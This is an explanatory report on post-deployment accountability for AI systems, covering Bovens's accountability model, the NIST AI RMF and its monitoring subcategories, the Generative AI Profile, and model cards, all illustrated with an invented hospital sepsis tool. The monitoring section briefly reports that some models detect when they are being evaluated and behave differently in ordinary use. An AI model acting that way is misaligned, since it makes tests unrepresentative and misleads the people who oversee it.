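# Accountability for AI systems after deployment: monitoring, audits, model cards and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

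## What accountability requires once an AI system is in use

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to rank job applicants, flag suspected fraud, read medical scans and answer customers. People choose a system's purpose, gather data, build a model and test it before deployment, the point at which somebody starts to rely on its outputs. The system may then run for years. Accountability after deployment means that other people can make the system's builders and operators explain how it behaves during that time, and can make them bear consequences if the explanation is poor. Published documents, logs, statistical checks, complaint channels, audits and laws all help to achieve this, though some are more effective than others.

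In this report, a developer builds a model or system, and a deployer uses it on real people or tasks. One company can be both, but the deployer is often a customer that knows little about how the product works.

In an invented example, a hospital buys a tool that alerts nurses to likely sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs prompt treatment. The tool computes a risk score from the vital signs and laboratory results in patients' electronic records, and alerts the ward nurse when the score passes a threshold. The nurse examines the patient and decides whether to call a doctor. The vendor trained the model on records from other hospitals and sends out software updates from time to time. The vendor is the developer and the hospital is the deployer.

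### Actor, forum and consequences

The most widely used definition of accountability comes from the study of government. In Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), accountability links two parties, an actor and a forum. The actor must explain its conduct to the forum and defend it, the forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a single person, such as a manager or a journalist, or a body such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. Bovens wrote that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he proposed this narrow meaning because he found the word nearly useless for judging whether the institutions of the European Union were accountable.

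In practice, accountability has three stages. Suppose a patient dies of sepsis and the hospital's AI tool never raised an alert. Management first tells the hospital's board what the tool did, which version was running and what the staff knew. The board then questions management, perhaps about why nobody had checked the tool on similar patients. Finally, the board makes a judgment, and may dismiss a manager, suspend the tool or decide that everyone acted reasonably.

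Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that this possibility is also necessary, because it separates being held to account from handing over information without commitment. He does not require that consequences follow, so a forum that approves of what it hears has still held the actor to account. He avoids the word "sanction" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress. Bad publicity can count as a consequence, and so can a penalty that another body imposes after reading the forum's findings.

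Bovens distinguishes at least five kinds of forum, and a public hospital could face all of them over one death. A minister may have to answer to parliament (political accountability), a court may hear a negligence claim (legal), an inspectorate may visit (administrative), and a disciplinary tribunal may examine a doctor's conduct (professional). A patients' group may also demand an explanation (social), though Bovens doubts that such groups always qualify as forums, since they often have no way to pass judgment or impose consequences. These bodies want different information and apply different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A file that satisfies the court may not show the patients' group whether the tool works as well for them as for others.

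### Who answers, and at what stage

Maranke Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, took Bovens's scheme, which was written about officials, and applied it to software. She gathered 242 English-language articles published from 2008 to 2018, selected 93 as the core of the literature, and sorted their arguments by Bovens's elements: who the actor is, who the forum is, how the two relate, what the account must contain, and what consequences can follow. Few of the articles drew on accountability theory. Many called for new administrative authorities to oversee algorithms, but most left their design vague. The review covers what scholars argued and does not measure whether any arrangement changed an organisation's behaviour.

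Wieringa divides actors into decision makers, developers and users, and the sepsis threshold shows why the distinction matters. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also gives nurses more false alarms. She notes that specifications often omit the balance between kinds of error, so developers need to recognise it as an ethical choice and raise it. Some of the work she reviews argues that the more choices a developer withholds from users, the more it has to answer for. By that rule, a vendor that fixes the threshold in the code must explain it, but much of that responsibility shifts to the hospital if the hospital can change the threshold.

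She also says an account is due at every stage. Before building starts, it should cover why anyone needs the system, which alternatives the team considered and whom the system will affect. During design and testing, it should cover how the system works, what the tests found and what the team changed as a result. Afterwards, somebody has to check whether the system still matches its specification and the values behind it. The stages overlap because software teams go back and redo earlier work.

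The table sets out the lifecycle of the sepsis tool. It draws on the task descriptions in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Stage | Work | Who acts in the sepsis case |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Set the purpose, assumptions and requirements | Vendor's product managers and clinical advisers |
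| Data collection | Gather and clean records, document their origin | Vendor's data engineers, hospitals that supply records |
| Building | Train and adjust the model | Vendor's machine-learning staff |
| Testing | Check the model and the assumptions behind it | Vendor's testers, ideally with separate people to verify their work |
| Purchase and deployment | Choose a product, pilot it, connect it to the records, train nurses | Hospital's purchasing, IT and nursing leads, with vendor support |
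| Operation and monitoring | Act on alerts, track errors, install updates | Nurses, doctors, the hospital's data team, vendor's engineers |
| Withdrawal | Switch the tool off, keep the evidence | Hospital management and vendor |

Testing has its own row in the table, but NIST treats it as work for the whole lifecycle. The table has no row for patients. NIST lists affected people as a separate audience whose role is to inform those who do the work, which in Bovens's terms falls well short of being able to judge them.

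How much responsibility passes to the buyer at purchase is open to dispute. The Center for Inclusive Change, commenting on a draft of the framework in *AI Actors Across the AI Lifecycle*, asked NIST to add stages for the buyer, including procurement and grievance handling. This is an improvement, since a hospital makes some of its most important choices before it signs a contract. An accompanying table gave the buyer full control and accountability for deployment, and the developer little or no control over deployment or monitoring. Responsibility for the sepsis tool is harder to divide, because the vendor still writes the updates, holds the training data, and may be the only party able to explain a strange score. NIST instead says that all the actors share responsibility, which is fair but leaves a forum with no particular actor to call to account.

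Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. It can hold the organisation liable as a single body, hold the person at the top responsible for everything, hold any member responsible for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. Medical tribunals judge individual contributions. This works well when a nurse ignored a clear alert, but much less well when an update, a badly chosen threshold and an understaffed night shift each contributed a little to a death. In that case, it is more sensible to call the hospital and the vendor to account.

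### Why a test before release cannot discharge the duty

A test gives evidence about one version of a system, on one set of cases, under one set of conditions, and all three change in a hospital.

A sepsis alert tool that the vendor tested on records from elsewhere may be used on different patients once a hospital buys it. The hospital may treat older people, or may open a cancer ward a year after the purchase. NIST warns that training data can become outdated or stop matching the setting in which a system operates, a change engineers call drift. Users also change how they respond to the tool. A nurse who has answered thirty false alarms may be slow to answer the next one, while a new colleague may trust the tool so much that she stops looking for sepsis when there is no alert. Changes in work routines matter too. If a ward starts taking temperatures every two hours instead of every four,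 the tool receives different inputs from the same patients.

The software itself can change after deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in 2025 and on a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants said they struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features against their own policies before turning them on. After a few updates, a hospital may be running a version that nobody has tested.

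Rao and colleagues add that AI outputs are typically non-deterministic, meaning the same input can produce different behaviour. This applies most to generative systems. A conventional risk score returns the same number for the same data. But suppose the vendor adds a language model that writes the nurse a short note on why the patient is at risk. Two notes on the same record might stress different findings, and one of them might be wrong. A single good result in testing is little evidence of how often the model will write a wrong note. The report also mentions models that detect when they are being evaluated, which may therefore behave differently in ordinary use.

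These are the views of practitioners and researchers, and the workshops did not count how often each problem occurs. Rao and colleagues still call testing before release valuable. Without it, the hospital would have no baseline for noticing a change.

Even if a vendor froze the software and retested every update, the patients, nurses and ward routines could still change. Testing also cannot provide accountability by itself, because accountability, as Bovens defines it, concerns past conduct. On the day the hospital switches the tool on, it has not yet ignored a warning, postponed an update or dismissed a complaint, so it has no such conduct to explain. Wieringa concludes that somebody should periodically reassess whether anyone still needs the system, whether it still works and whether the assumptions behind it still hold.

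### Transparency, monitoring, audit and accountability

People often use these four words as if they were interchangeable, and an organisation can do well at one while neglecting the others.

Transparency means that information about a system is available to people who want it. The vendor might publish its test results, or the hospital might tell patients that the tool exists. NIST writes that accountability "presupposes transparency". Bovens agrees but says transparency is not enough, because publishing information does not ensure that any particular forum will scrutinise it. Wieringa adds that even a fully visible system does not show why somebody judged it good enough to use. For example, inspecting the sepsis model would not reveal who chose the threshold or why. The ethicist Deborah Johnson similarly argues that public debate dwells on the opacity of algorithms and so works with too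 narrow an idea of accountability.

Monitoring after deployment includes any tracking, evaluation or data collection, continuous or periodic, that measures how the system performs in use. An audit is a structured examination of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, and ends in a finding. It depends on auditability, meaning records and access good enough for someone other than the operator to check the operator's claims. An auditor can act as a forum or supply findings to one. Bovens points out that many public audit offices can expose waste but cannot order a remedy, so they must rely on a parliament to apply pressure.

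Good monitoring does not by itself make anyone accountable. Suppose a hospital's data team checks its sepsis tool every day, using a dashboard that shows the alerts on each ward, the share that nurses dismiss, and the sepsis cases that arrived with no alert. In March the team sees that the tool misses far more cases on the maternity ward than elsewhere. It writes to the vendor, learns that a correction will come in the autumn, and leaves the tool running. Nobody tells the ward's nurses, no committee receives the figures, patients do not know that the tool exists, and no outside body has asked for the data or has a right to it. The monitoring is excellent, but nobody is in a position to ask why the tool stayed on, and nobody would face consequences however bad the answer was.

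The hospital's patient safety committee could receive the figures every month, call in the head of the data team, and order the tool off a ward. This modest change would fix much of the problem. Although the committee is internal, Wieringa counts internal forums as genuine ones, partly because outsiders can do little to hold an organisation accountable unless it has its own practices in place. Outsiders may still have reason to doubt such a committee. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures.

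### The duties of vendor, hospital and regulator

What each party legally owes depends on the country and the product. The division of labour in outline is easier to state.

Because the vendor knows how the tool was developed, it should tell the hospital what the tool is for, which patients it performed well or badly on in testing, and what each update changes. It should also investigate faults that hospitals report and warn its other customers about them. The vendor is accountable first to the hospital, provided that the contract gives the hospital a right to ask questions and some remedy if the answers are unsatisfactory. A hospital that signs a contract without these terms gives up most of its leverage.

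The hospital knows its patients and wards. Its duties are to check the tool on its own population before relying on it, decide who sets the threshold and record why, train the nurses, monitor the results, take complaints from staff and families, and switch the tool off when it does more harm than good. It answers for these duties to its board, regulators, courts and patients, though patients who don't know about the tool can hardly ask about it.

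The regulator is mainly a forum. It sets conditions for sale or use, demands information, questions both companies and hospitals, and can restrict a product or penalise those responsible for it. To do this, it needs staff who understand the evidence, and it needs to hear about failures from someone other than the parties it oversees. It is also an actor, because it answers to a minister or a legislature for what it inspected and what it allowed.

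## What the NIST framework asks of those who run AI systems

A hospital that accepts these duties must still turn them into jobs, measurements and decisions. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a guide to doing so. The agency, which develops technical standards and measurement methods, released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, after Congress called for it in a 2020 law. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency published several drafts for comment and held a series of workshops. NIST counted more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government that contributed over 18 months. Organisations of any size can use the framework, but NIST cannot require them to.

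The central part of the framework, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides AI risk management into four functions, which are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result for an organisation to achieve but does not prescribe a method. The result in GOVERN 1.6, for instance, is that the organisation has the means and enough resources to keep an inventory of its AI systems. A companion document, the Playbook, suggests actions for each subcategory. About twenty subcategories directly concern systems already in use.

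### The four functions

The Govern function concerns the whole organisation. Its leaders set policies, assign responsibilities, train staff and decide how much risk they will accept, which NIST calls risk tolerance. Before anyone buys a sepsis tool, the hospital's leaders might decide that no clinical AI goes live without a named owner and a limit on how many cases it may miss.

Map means working out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm. The hospital's team might write down that the tool supports nurses and does not replace their judgement, list the wards that would use it, and note that the vendor trained it on data from very few pregnant patients. The hospital should then know enough to decide whether to go ahead.

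The Measure function covers testing and tracking a system throughout its life. NIST also asks organisations to write down any risks they cannot or will not measure.

In the Manage function, the organisation acts on its findings. It ranks its risks, assigns money and staff to them, and chooses a response. It can reduce a risk, transfer it (through insurance or a contract, for example), avoid it by not using the system, or accept it.

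NIST expects most users to begin with Govern and Map, but allows any order and expects them to repeat the work as circumstances change. The functions depend on one another. MEASURE 2.4, for example, covers how the components identified under Map behave in use, so a component the team missed at that stage may escape monitoring. MEASURE 3.1 partly fills this gap by also covering unanticipated risks.

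### MANAGE 4.1 and the monitoring plan

MANAGE 4.1 comes closest to fully describing the work of running a deployed system. It describes an organisation that has put a monitoring plan into practice and lists the plan's elements. For each element, the table shows what the hospital would need and the closest match among the nine actions listed for this subcategory in *Manage*, the NIST Playbook chapter on the function.

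| Element | What the hospital would need | Nearest suggested action |
|---|---|---|
| A plan in operation | Staff who run the checks on a schedule | Track performance and effects; repeat tests of validity, reliability, bias, privacy and security after deployment |
| Input from users and others | A way to report bad alerts, and somebody who reads the reports | Keep up regular communication with people inside and outside the organisation |
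| Appeal | A way for a patient or family to contest a decision that relied on the score | None |
| Override | Authority for a nurse to call a doctor whatever the score | None |
| Decommissioning | A rule for withdrawing the tool | Withdraw systems that exceed the organisation's risk tolerance |
| Incident response | Steps to follow after a missed case | Respond to harms and document them; share errors and near-misses with incident databases and similar organisations |
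| Recovery | A way to screen patients while the tool is off, and to bring it back safely | None |
| Change management | A review of each update before staff rely on it | Track changes to datasets, such as deletions and corrections |

The remaining suggestions are to test the system in realistic conditions before deployment and to schedule regular red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to make it fail. NIST does not say how often to hold these exercises.

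To meet the first two elements of MANAGE 4.1, an organisation must carry out its plan, not just write one, and must evaluate the input it collects. A hospital's email address for complaints about the sepsis tool would achieve little if nobody compared the complaints with the tool's record.

Override and appeal serve different people. A nurse uses override when she sees that a patient with a low sepsis score is grey and confused, and calls the doctor anyway. Appeal is for the patient or family and usually comes afterwards. It fits the sepsis tool awkwardly because a low score does not formally refuse anybody anything, though a family could still contest a decision not to examine someone. Appeal may be the most important element on the list for a system that screens applications for welfare payments.

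Oddly, the suggested actions leave out both. The framework covers some of the missing material elsewhere: MEASURE 3.3 addresses appeals, the advice on MANAGE 2.4 addresses backup systems, and the advice on MANAGE 4.3 includes a log of system changes. A hospital that drew its tasks only from the entry for MANAGE 4.1 would miss all of this.

### Applying the framework to the sepsis tool

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example follows the framework in full. It would first name the people responsible for the tool. GOVERN 2.1 calls for written roles and lines of communication that staff throughout the organisation understand, and GOVERN 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about risk. The hospital might make the chief medical officer responsible for keeping the tool in use, the head of the data team responsible for monthly checks, and a senior nurse on each ward responsible for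 passing on complaints. Under GOVERN 1.6, it would list the tool in an inventory, with its version, the wards that use it and its owner.

GOVERN 1.5 adds the easily overlooked duty to review the risk management process itself regularly, at a frequency the organisation has set. In the maternity ward case, such a review would have shown that the data team's figures never reached anyone with authority.

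Next, the data team would count alerts, dismissed alerts and sepsis cases without an alert, because MEASURE 2.4 covers how the system and its components behave in use. Under MEASURE 3.1, the team would compare the tool's actual performance with what the hospital intended and look for new risks. MANAGE 2.2 covers sustaining the system's value, and the Playbook connects it to drift. It suggests remedies such as a business rule limiting the system's outputs in certain settings. For example, the hospital could hide the score for patients under 16 if the vendor never tested the tool on children.

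Under MEASURE 3.2, organisations should consider how to track risks that have no ready measure. The hospital might worry that nurses have stopped looking for sepsis when the tool gives no alert, which no dashboard shows directly. A senior nurse could read the notes of thirty patients a month who had no alert and judge whether staff checked them as carefully as before. This is slow and subjective, but better than not tracking the risk.

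Under MEASURE 3.3, users and affected communities should be able to report problems and appeal outcomes, and the organisation should use these reports when it evaluates the system. MEASURE 4.3 covers identifying improvements or declines through consultation and field data. If midwives say that the tool ignores their patients, the data team should examine the maternity figures.

The hospital's monitoring also covers the vendor's work. Under MANAGE 3.1, an organisation monitors the risks of third-party products and services, and the Playbook advises it to apply its own risk tolerance to them. The Playbook lists warning signs that a buyer can see without access to the code, such as an irregular release schedule, thin documentation, and updates that do not work with older versions. MANAGE 3.2 covers pre-trained models, which a developer gets from someone else and adapts. If the vendor built its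 note-writing feature on another company's language model, the hospital's sepsis tool depends on a third party with which the hospital may have no contract. The Playbook recommends listing such models in the inventory and monitoring them independently and continually. A hospital could hardly do this without the vendor's help, and the framework gives it no way to get that help beyond what its contract provides.

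Under MANAGE 2.4, an organisation should be able to bypass, disengage or deactivate a system that performs in ways inconsistent with its intended use, and its staff should know who is responsible for doing so. NIST does not specify who that should be. A sensible hospital would let the nurse in charge suspend alerts on one ward overnight and reserve permanent withdrawal of the tool for the chief medical officer. The Playbook also suggests reviewing shutdown thresholds in advance, keeping backup systems ready, and preserving material for forensic, regulatory and legal review.

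The Playbook says an organisation may need to deactivate a system when, for example, the risks exceed its tolerance or the fixes are beyond its capacity. The maternity ward meets the second condition in March, since only the vendor can correct the model and the correction will not arrive until autumn. Even so, switching the tool off is not obviously right, because it still catches some cases and the hospital would lose that help. The decision depends on whether nurses would do better scoring vital signs by hand than using a poor tool they half-trust. MANAGE 2.1 prompts this comparison by recommending that organisations consider non-AI alternatives.

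Three further subcategories concern planning for problems. MANAGE 2.3 covers responding to previously unknown risks, GOVERN 6.2 covers contingency plans for failures in third-party systems the organisation considers high-risk, and GOVERN 1.7 covers withdrawing a system safely. The hospital could meet all three with a short written procedure for running the wards without the tool, provided staff rehearsed it.

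The last step is to tell people about incidents. GOVERN 4.3 calls for practices that let organisations test AI systems, identify incidents and share information. Under MANAGE 4.3, the organisation communicates incidents and errors to the relevant people, including affected communities. The Playbook recommends a database of errors, near-misses and harms that records the date, number of reports, severity and response. It also recommends a separate database of changes to the system, with the reason for each change and how staff tested it. In March, the hospital would tell the ward's nurses and doctors at once, report the fault to the vendor, and find some way to inform patients. How it should inform "affected communities" is open to argument. A notice on the hospital's website might be enough to meet the requirement, though a woman whose sepsis went unnoticed would reasonably expect someone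 to speak to her directly.

MANAGE 4.2 applies when the autumn correction arrives. It links updates to measurable improvement and to regular engagement with interested parties. The hospital should therefore decide beforehand how much better the tool must perform on maternity patients, and show the midwives the result. The Playbook notes that an improvement need not involve the model. For example, more frequent temperature readings might help as much as new software.

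### How far this amounts to accountability

A hospital that did all of this would be far better run than the one in the earlier example. It is less clear that it would be more accountable, because NIST uses the word differently from Bovens. In the category GOVERN 2, "accountability structures" means that the right teams have the authority, responsibility and training to manage risk. This identifies the actor but not a forum to which the actor must answer, and Bovens's definition requires both.

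The framework is voluntary, and an organisation may pick the subcategories that suit it. NIST states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". The framework sets no thresholds, such as how many missed sepsis cases are too many. The organisation judges that by its own risk tolerance, which it determines under GOVERN 1.3 and MAP 1.5. Much of the rest of the framework depends on that tolerance. MEASURE 2.6 describes a system whose remaining risk does not exceed it, and MEASURE 1.3 makes consultation of outside experts and affected communities depend on it. MEASURE 1.3 also allows internal experts who did not build the system to carry out regular assessments without outsiders.

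The chief medical officer could set a hospital-wide limit on missed cases, find that the overall figure falls below it, and record a decision to accept the risk on the maternity ward until autumn. MANAGE 1.3 allows acceptance as one response to risk. The hospital would have a named executive, a measurement, a documented decision and a review date, and it would keep using the tool. As long as the hospital told people what it was doing, an outsider who thought the decision terrible could not easily say which part of the framework it had broken.

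The framework is flexible for good reasons. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes it as meant for every sector and every use, and for organisations with very different resources. A missed case matters far more in a sepsis tool than in a program that recommends films, so a common error limit would make no sense. Clinicians and medical regulators, not NIST, know what error rate a hospital ward can bear. Methods for measuring many risks are also immature, and a number fixed in 2023 could have locked in a poor test. A rigid list might encourage staff to tick boxes, or put off a small clinic that could manage ten subcategories but not 72. NIST also cannot compel anyone to use the framework, so it would have had no effect if organisations had found it unusable.

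The AI RMF's flexibility, however, lets an organisation write the standard by which others will judge it, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to choose a high tolerance for risk. Two hospitals can both say they follow the framework when one measures performance on every ward and the other only holds an annual meeting. Patients cannot tell the difference from that claim, nor can a buyer who sees it in a vendor's brochure, and NIST does not inspect either hospital. Many subcategories describe processes that are "in place", a condition much easier to meet with documents than with results.

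Both arguments are partly right. It makes sense for a framework that covers every sector to leave out numbers, but that doesn't mean nobody should set them. A hospital board could adopt the subcategories, limit the share of cases the tool may miss on any ward, and demand an explanation whenever a ward exceeds that limit. A buyer could write similar terms into a contract, and some laws refer to the framework. In each case the framework provides a good list of questions, and somebody other than NIST provides the forum and the consequences. A company's statement that it "aligns with the AI RMF" should not reassure anyone until the company says which subcategories it applied, what limits it set and who checked.

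### Whether it reduces harm

Evidence that the framework reduces harm is lacking. NIST collects examples of how organisations use and build on it, which can help others do the same, but they show only that organisations have adopted it. No study seems to have compared harm from AI systems in organisations that adopted the framework with harm in similar organisations that did not.

Such a study would be difficult. Users may choose their subcategories, so hospitals could adopt the framework in very different ways, and a researcher would first have to record what each one did. Hospitals that adopt a voluntary framework are probably already more careful, so they might have fewer accidents anyway. Counting reported incidents would also mislead, because a hospital that sets up the error database described under MANAGE 4.3 will record more errors in its first year, even if its patients are safer.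 A fairer test would measure patient outcomes directly. For example, researchers could review patient records for late treatment of sepsis before and after hospitals introduced particular practices, and compare them with records from hospitals that introduced the practices later.

For now, the case for the framework is that its parts seem likely to help. An organisation is unlikely to be worse off for knowing which AI systems it runs or for having decided who can turn them off. But the paperwork takes time that a hospital could use for nursing. Without evidence about which subcategories help most, it makes sense for a small organisation to start with those that would clearly have helped in a known failure. For the sepsis tool, these are a named owner, results broken down by ward, the authority to switch it off, and a duty to tell staff.

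### What the Generative AI Profile adds

Because the framework is general, NIST has published profiles that apply it to a particular technology or sector. The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), released on 26 July 2024, covers systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST describes it as a way to identify the distinctive risks of generative AI and choose actions to manage them.

The profile sets out twelve risks and ties its suggested actions to the subcategories of the AI RMF. One of the risks is confabulation, NIST's term for false content stated confidently. Under MANAGE 4.1, the profile suggests that organisations set up processes to monitor deployed systems for confabulation and check that the people who handle reported problems can evaluate the system. It also covers incidents more fully than the original framework did, and suggests that organisations review their response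 after an incident to find out whether staff followed the procedure and whether it worked.

This would help the hospital if the vendor added the note-writing feature. The original measurements would not detect a note that cites a fever the patient never had, because the score, the alert and the outcome could all be correct. Staff would have to compare a sample of notes with the patients' records and count the invented findings. The profile gives the hospital a reason to do this but doesn't specify an acceptable rate of invented findings or a sample size. Rao and colleagues' later report, NIST AI 800-4, shows that the methods for monitoring such systems are still unsettled.

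On 7 April 2026 NIST released a concept note for another profile, this one for operators of critical infrastructure. NIST says the profile will point them to specific risk management practices. A profile for one sector could be much more concrete than the framework, though the concept note is only a first step.

### The revision

The framework is also due to change. In July 2025, *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) instructed NIST, through the Department of Commerce, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from it. A footnote identifies the document to be revised as AI RMF 1.0 and does not mention the Generative AI Profile. NIST's website still described the revision as in progress in August 2026, and no public draft seems to have appeared by early December. The Playbook will change only after the framework does.

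A draft may also use new terminology. President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI), according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By November, NIST was using the new term in its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The lawyer Jennifer Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name* (2026) that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

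Part of the instruction concerns references that the AI RMF barely contains. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. The Generative AI Profile does discuss them, but the plan's footnote does not cite it. The subcategory closest to climate is MEASURE 2.12, which covers the environmental impact of AI models. References to diversity are easier to find. GOVERN 3 names workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in its heading, GOVERN 3.1 calls for diverse teams to inform decisions about risk, and MAP 1.2 refers to demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context.

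The effect on monitoring for unequal performance depends on how broadly NIST reads the instruction. MEASURE 2.11 covers the evaluation of fairness and bias, and the Playbook's advice on MANAGE 4.1 includes checking both after deployment. Neither passage uses the words that the Action Plan lists, so on a narrow reading NIST would rewrite GOVERN 3.1 and MAP 1.2 and leave these two passages unchanged. Even then, it would need to avoid deleting all of GOVERN 3, because that would also remove GOVERN 3.2, which covers who oversees an AI system and how people and machines divide the work.

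On a broad reading, NIST could treat fairness as part of DEI and cut or weaken MEASURE 2.11. This would be a mistake, even for someone who supports the Action Plan's aims. A tool that misses sepsis in pregnant women does not work for some patients, and a hospital-wide average can hide the fault completely. The hospital could still compare its wards, since the framework has never required or forbidden this. But a data analyst who asks for money to do the comparison can now cite a line in a federal document, and after the revision she might have to make the case without that support.

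## Model cards: recording what was claimed at release

The hospital needs to know how well the vendor claimed the sepsis tool worked before it can show that the tool has become worse, or that it never worked on the maternity ward. The AI RMF recommends that organisations document test results and known limits, but prescribes no format. The best-known format is the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes its purpose, its tests and its performance for different groups of people.

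*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed model cards because people kept discovering biases in models only after companies had deployed them. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, and later helped show that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. Makers of electronic components already supplied datasheets showing how each part performed under different test conditions. Mitchell and colleagues wanted AI developers to do something similar for their models in one or two pages.

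### The nine sections

The table lists the sections they proposed, with invented entries for the sepsis tool.

| Section | What the developer records | Entry for the sepsis tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact address | Version 3.2; email address of the vendor's safety office |
| Intended use | Purposes, users, and uses that are out of scope | Supports nurses on adult wards; not for children |
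| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Age, sex, pregnancy, how often staff take temperatures |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Share of sepsis cases missed at a threshold of 0.6 |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, reasons for choosing them, processing | Records from two hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Training data | The same details, or at least the mix of groups | Records from nine hospitals, 1% from pregnant patients |
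| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Missed cases by age, by sex and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken to reduce them | False alarms may draw nurses away from other patients |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps and further tests | Test on maternity patients before using it there |

Under "factors", the developer lists everything that could plausibly affect performance, then the factors it tested, and explains any difference. A vendor that knows pregnancy affects performance but has too few records to test it would have to say so.

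The metrics section accounts for different people caring about different errors. In a surveillance system, the operators want few missed matches, while the people under surveillance want few false matches. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting every kind of error and explaining which kinds the developer tried hardest to avoid. They also ask for test data that outsiders can obtain, but are more lenient about training data, which companies often keep secret. Developers can adapt the suggested list of sections.

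### Breaking results down by group

The results section depends on disaggregated evaluation, which reports performance separately for each relevant group or condition, and for their combinations. Suppose the sepsis vendor takes the records of 1,000 patients who had sepsis and counts how many the tool missed.

| Cases missed | Under 40 | 40 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20 of 50 (40%) | 36 of 450 (8%) | 56 of 500 (11%) |
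| Men | 6 of 150 (4%) | 38 of 350 (11%) | 44 of 500 (9%) |
| Everyone | 26 of 200 (13%) | 74 of 800 (9%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The tool misses 10% of cases overall but 40% among women under 40, the group that includes most maternity patients. Separate totals by sex and age show only slightly worse results for women than for men and for younger patients than for older ones. Women under 40 make up only 5% of the sample, so their results barely affect the average, and excellent results for young men offset most of their effect on the under-40 total.

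Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a failed discrimination lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories, so it could not be discriminating against Black women. But the secretaries were all White and the Black factory workers were all men, so a Black woman had no chance of a job.

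Small groups give uncertain results. With 20 misses in 50 cases, a 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 28% to 54%, and even the low end is bad enough to act on. If the test had included only five young women and the tool had missed two, the rate would still be 40%, but the interval would run from about 12% to 77%. A card should therefore report intervals as well as percentages.

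A developer cannot test a model on every combination of patient groups. Ten factors with two groups each produce 1,024 combinations, most of which would contain hardly any patients. Mitchell and colleagues advise choosing groups based on the model's intended use and who is most vulnerable to unfair treatment. Records may not include race, and guessing it from a photograph raises privacy concerns, so the researchers prefer labels that people chose for themselves or labels clearly marked as someone else's perception.

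### Two sample cards

The first of the paper's two sample cards covers a model that detects whether a person in a photograph is smiling. The team trained and tested it on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The suggested uses include adding cartoon smiles to pictures and describing images to blind people. The card lists emotion detection as out of scope, because the people who labelled the photographs judged only how a face looked.

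At the chosen threshold, the error rates ranged from 0.04 to 0.14. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed a larger share of real smiles among men overall than among women. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might suit an app that finds "fun moments" in a photo album, but might not suit a diverse audience. They knew that skin type was important, but could not report results by it because CelebA had no skin type labels.

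The second card covers a model in Perspective API, a service from the Google unit Jigsaw that scores how likely readers are to find an online comment toxic. The testers wrote template sentences and swapped in different identity terms, so they could compare sentences that differed only in the group mentioned. They used pinned AUC, which measures how well the scores separate toxic from harmless comments when comments about one group are mixed with comments about others.

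Version 1 performed poorly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", as some users had already complained. Version 5 gave much more even results after Jigsaw worked to reduce the bias. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a card at launch might have exposed the problem earlier, though they caution that the template sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments. Each version also needs its own card, since the results for version 1 would badly misdescribe version 5.

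### How a card helps after release

After a model is deployed, the intended-use section helps establish who has to explain a bad outcome. The toxicity card rules out fully automated moderation. If a newspaper deleted comments based on the score alone and silenced a group of gay readers, it would have ignored a published limit and would have a lot to explain. If its moderators read every comment and the scores still misled them, Jigsaw would have more to explain.

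A vendor can abuse a model card by declaring every difficult use out of scope, which easily shifts the blame to its customers. A court or regulator should therefore compare the card with the vendor's advertising. If the sales staff promoted the sepsis tool to maternity hospitals, a line in the card excluding pregnant patients should give the vendor little protection.

The error rates reported in a sepsis model's card give a hospital a baseline for monitoring. If the card gives a miss rate of 10% and the hospital finds 16% in the first six months, it has good reason to question the vendor. The comparison is fair only if the hospital uses the same threshold and definition of sepsis, so the card must record both. The hospital would need further tests to tell whether the difference came from different patients, different software or chance.

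A dated card also preserves what the developer knew and claimed at the time. Barclay, Taylor and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Framework for Fostering Transparency in Shared Artificial Intelligence Models* that an audit may happen many years after a developer built a model, when ethical or legal standards have changed. With the original card, an auditor can distinguish a vendor that ignored the standards of its day from one whose tests look weak only by later standards.

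### What a card cannot do

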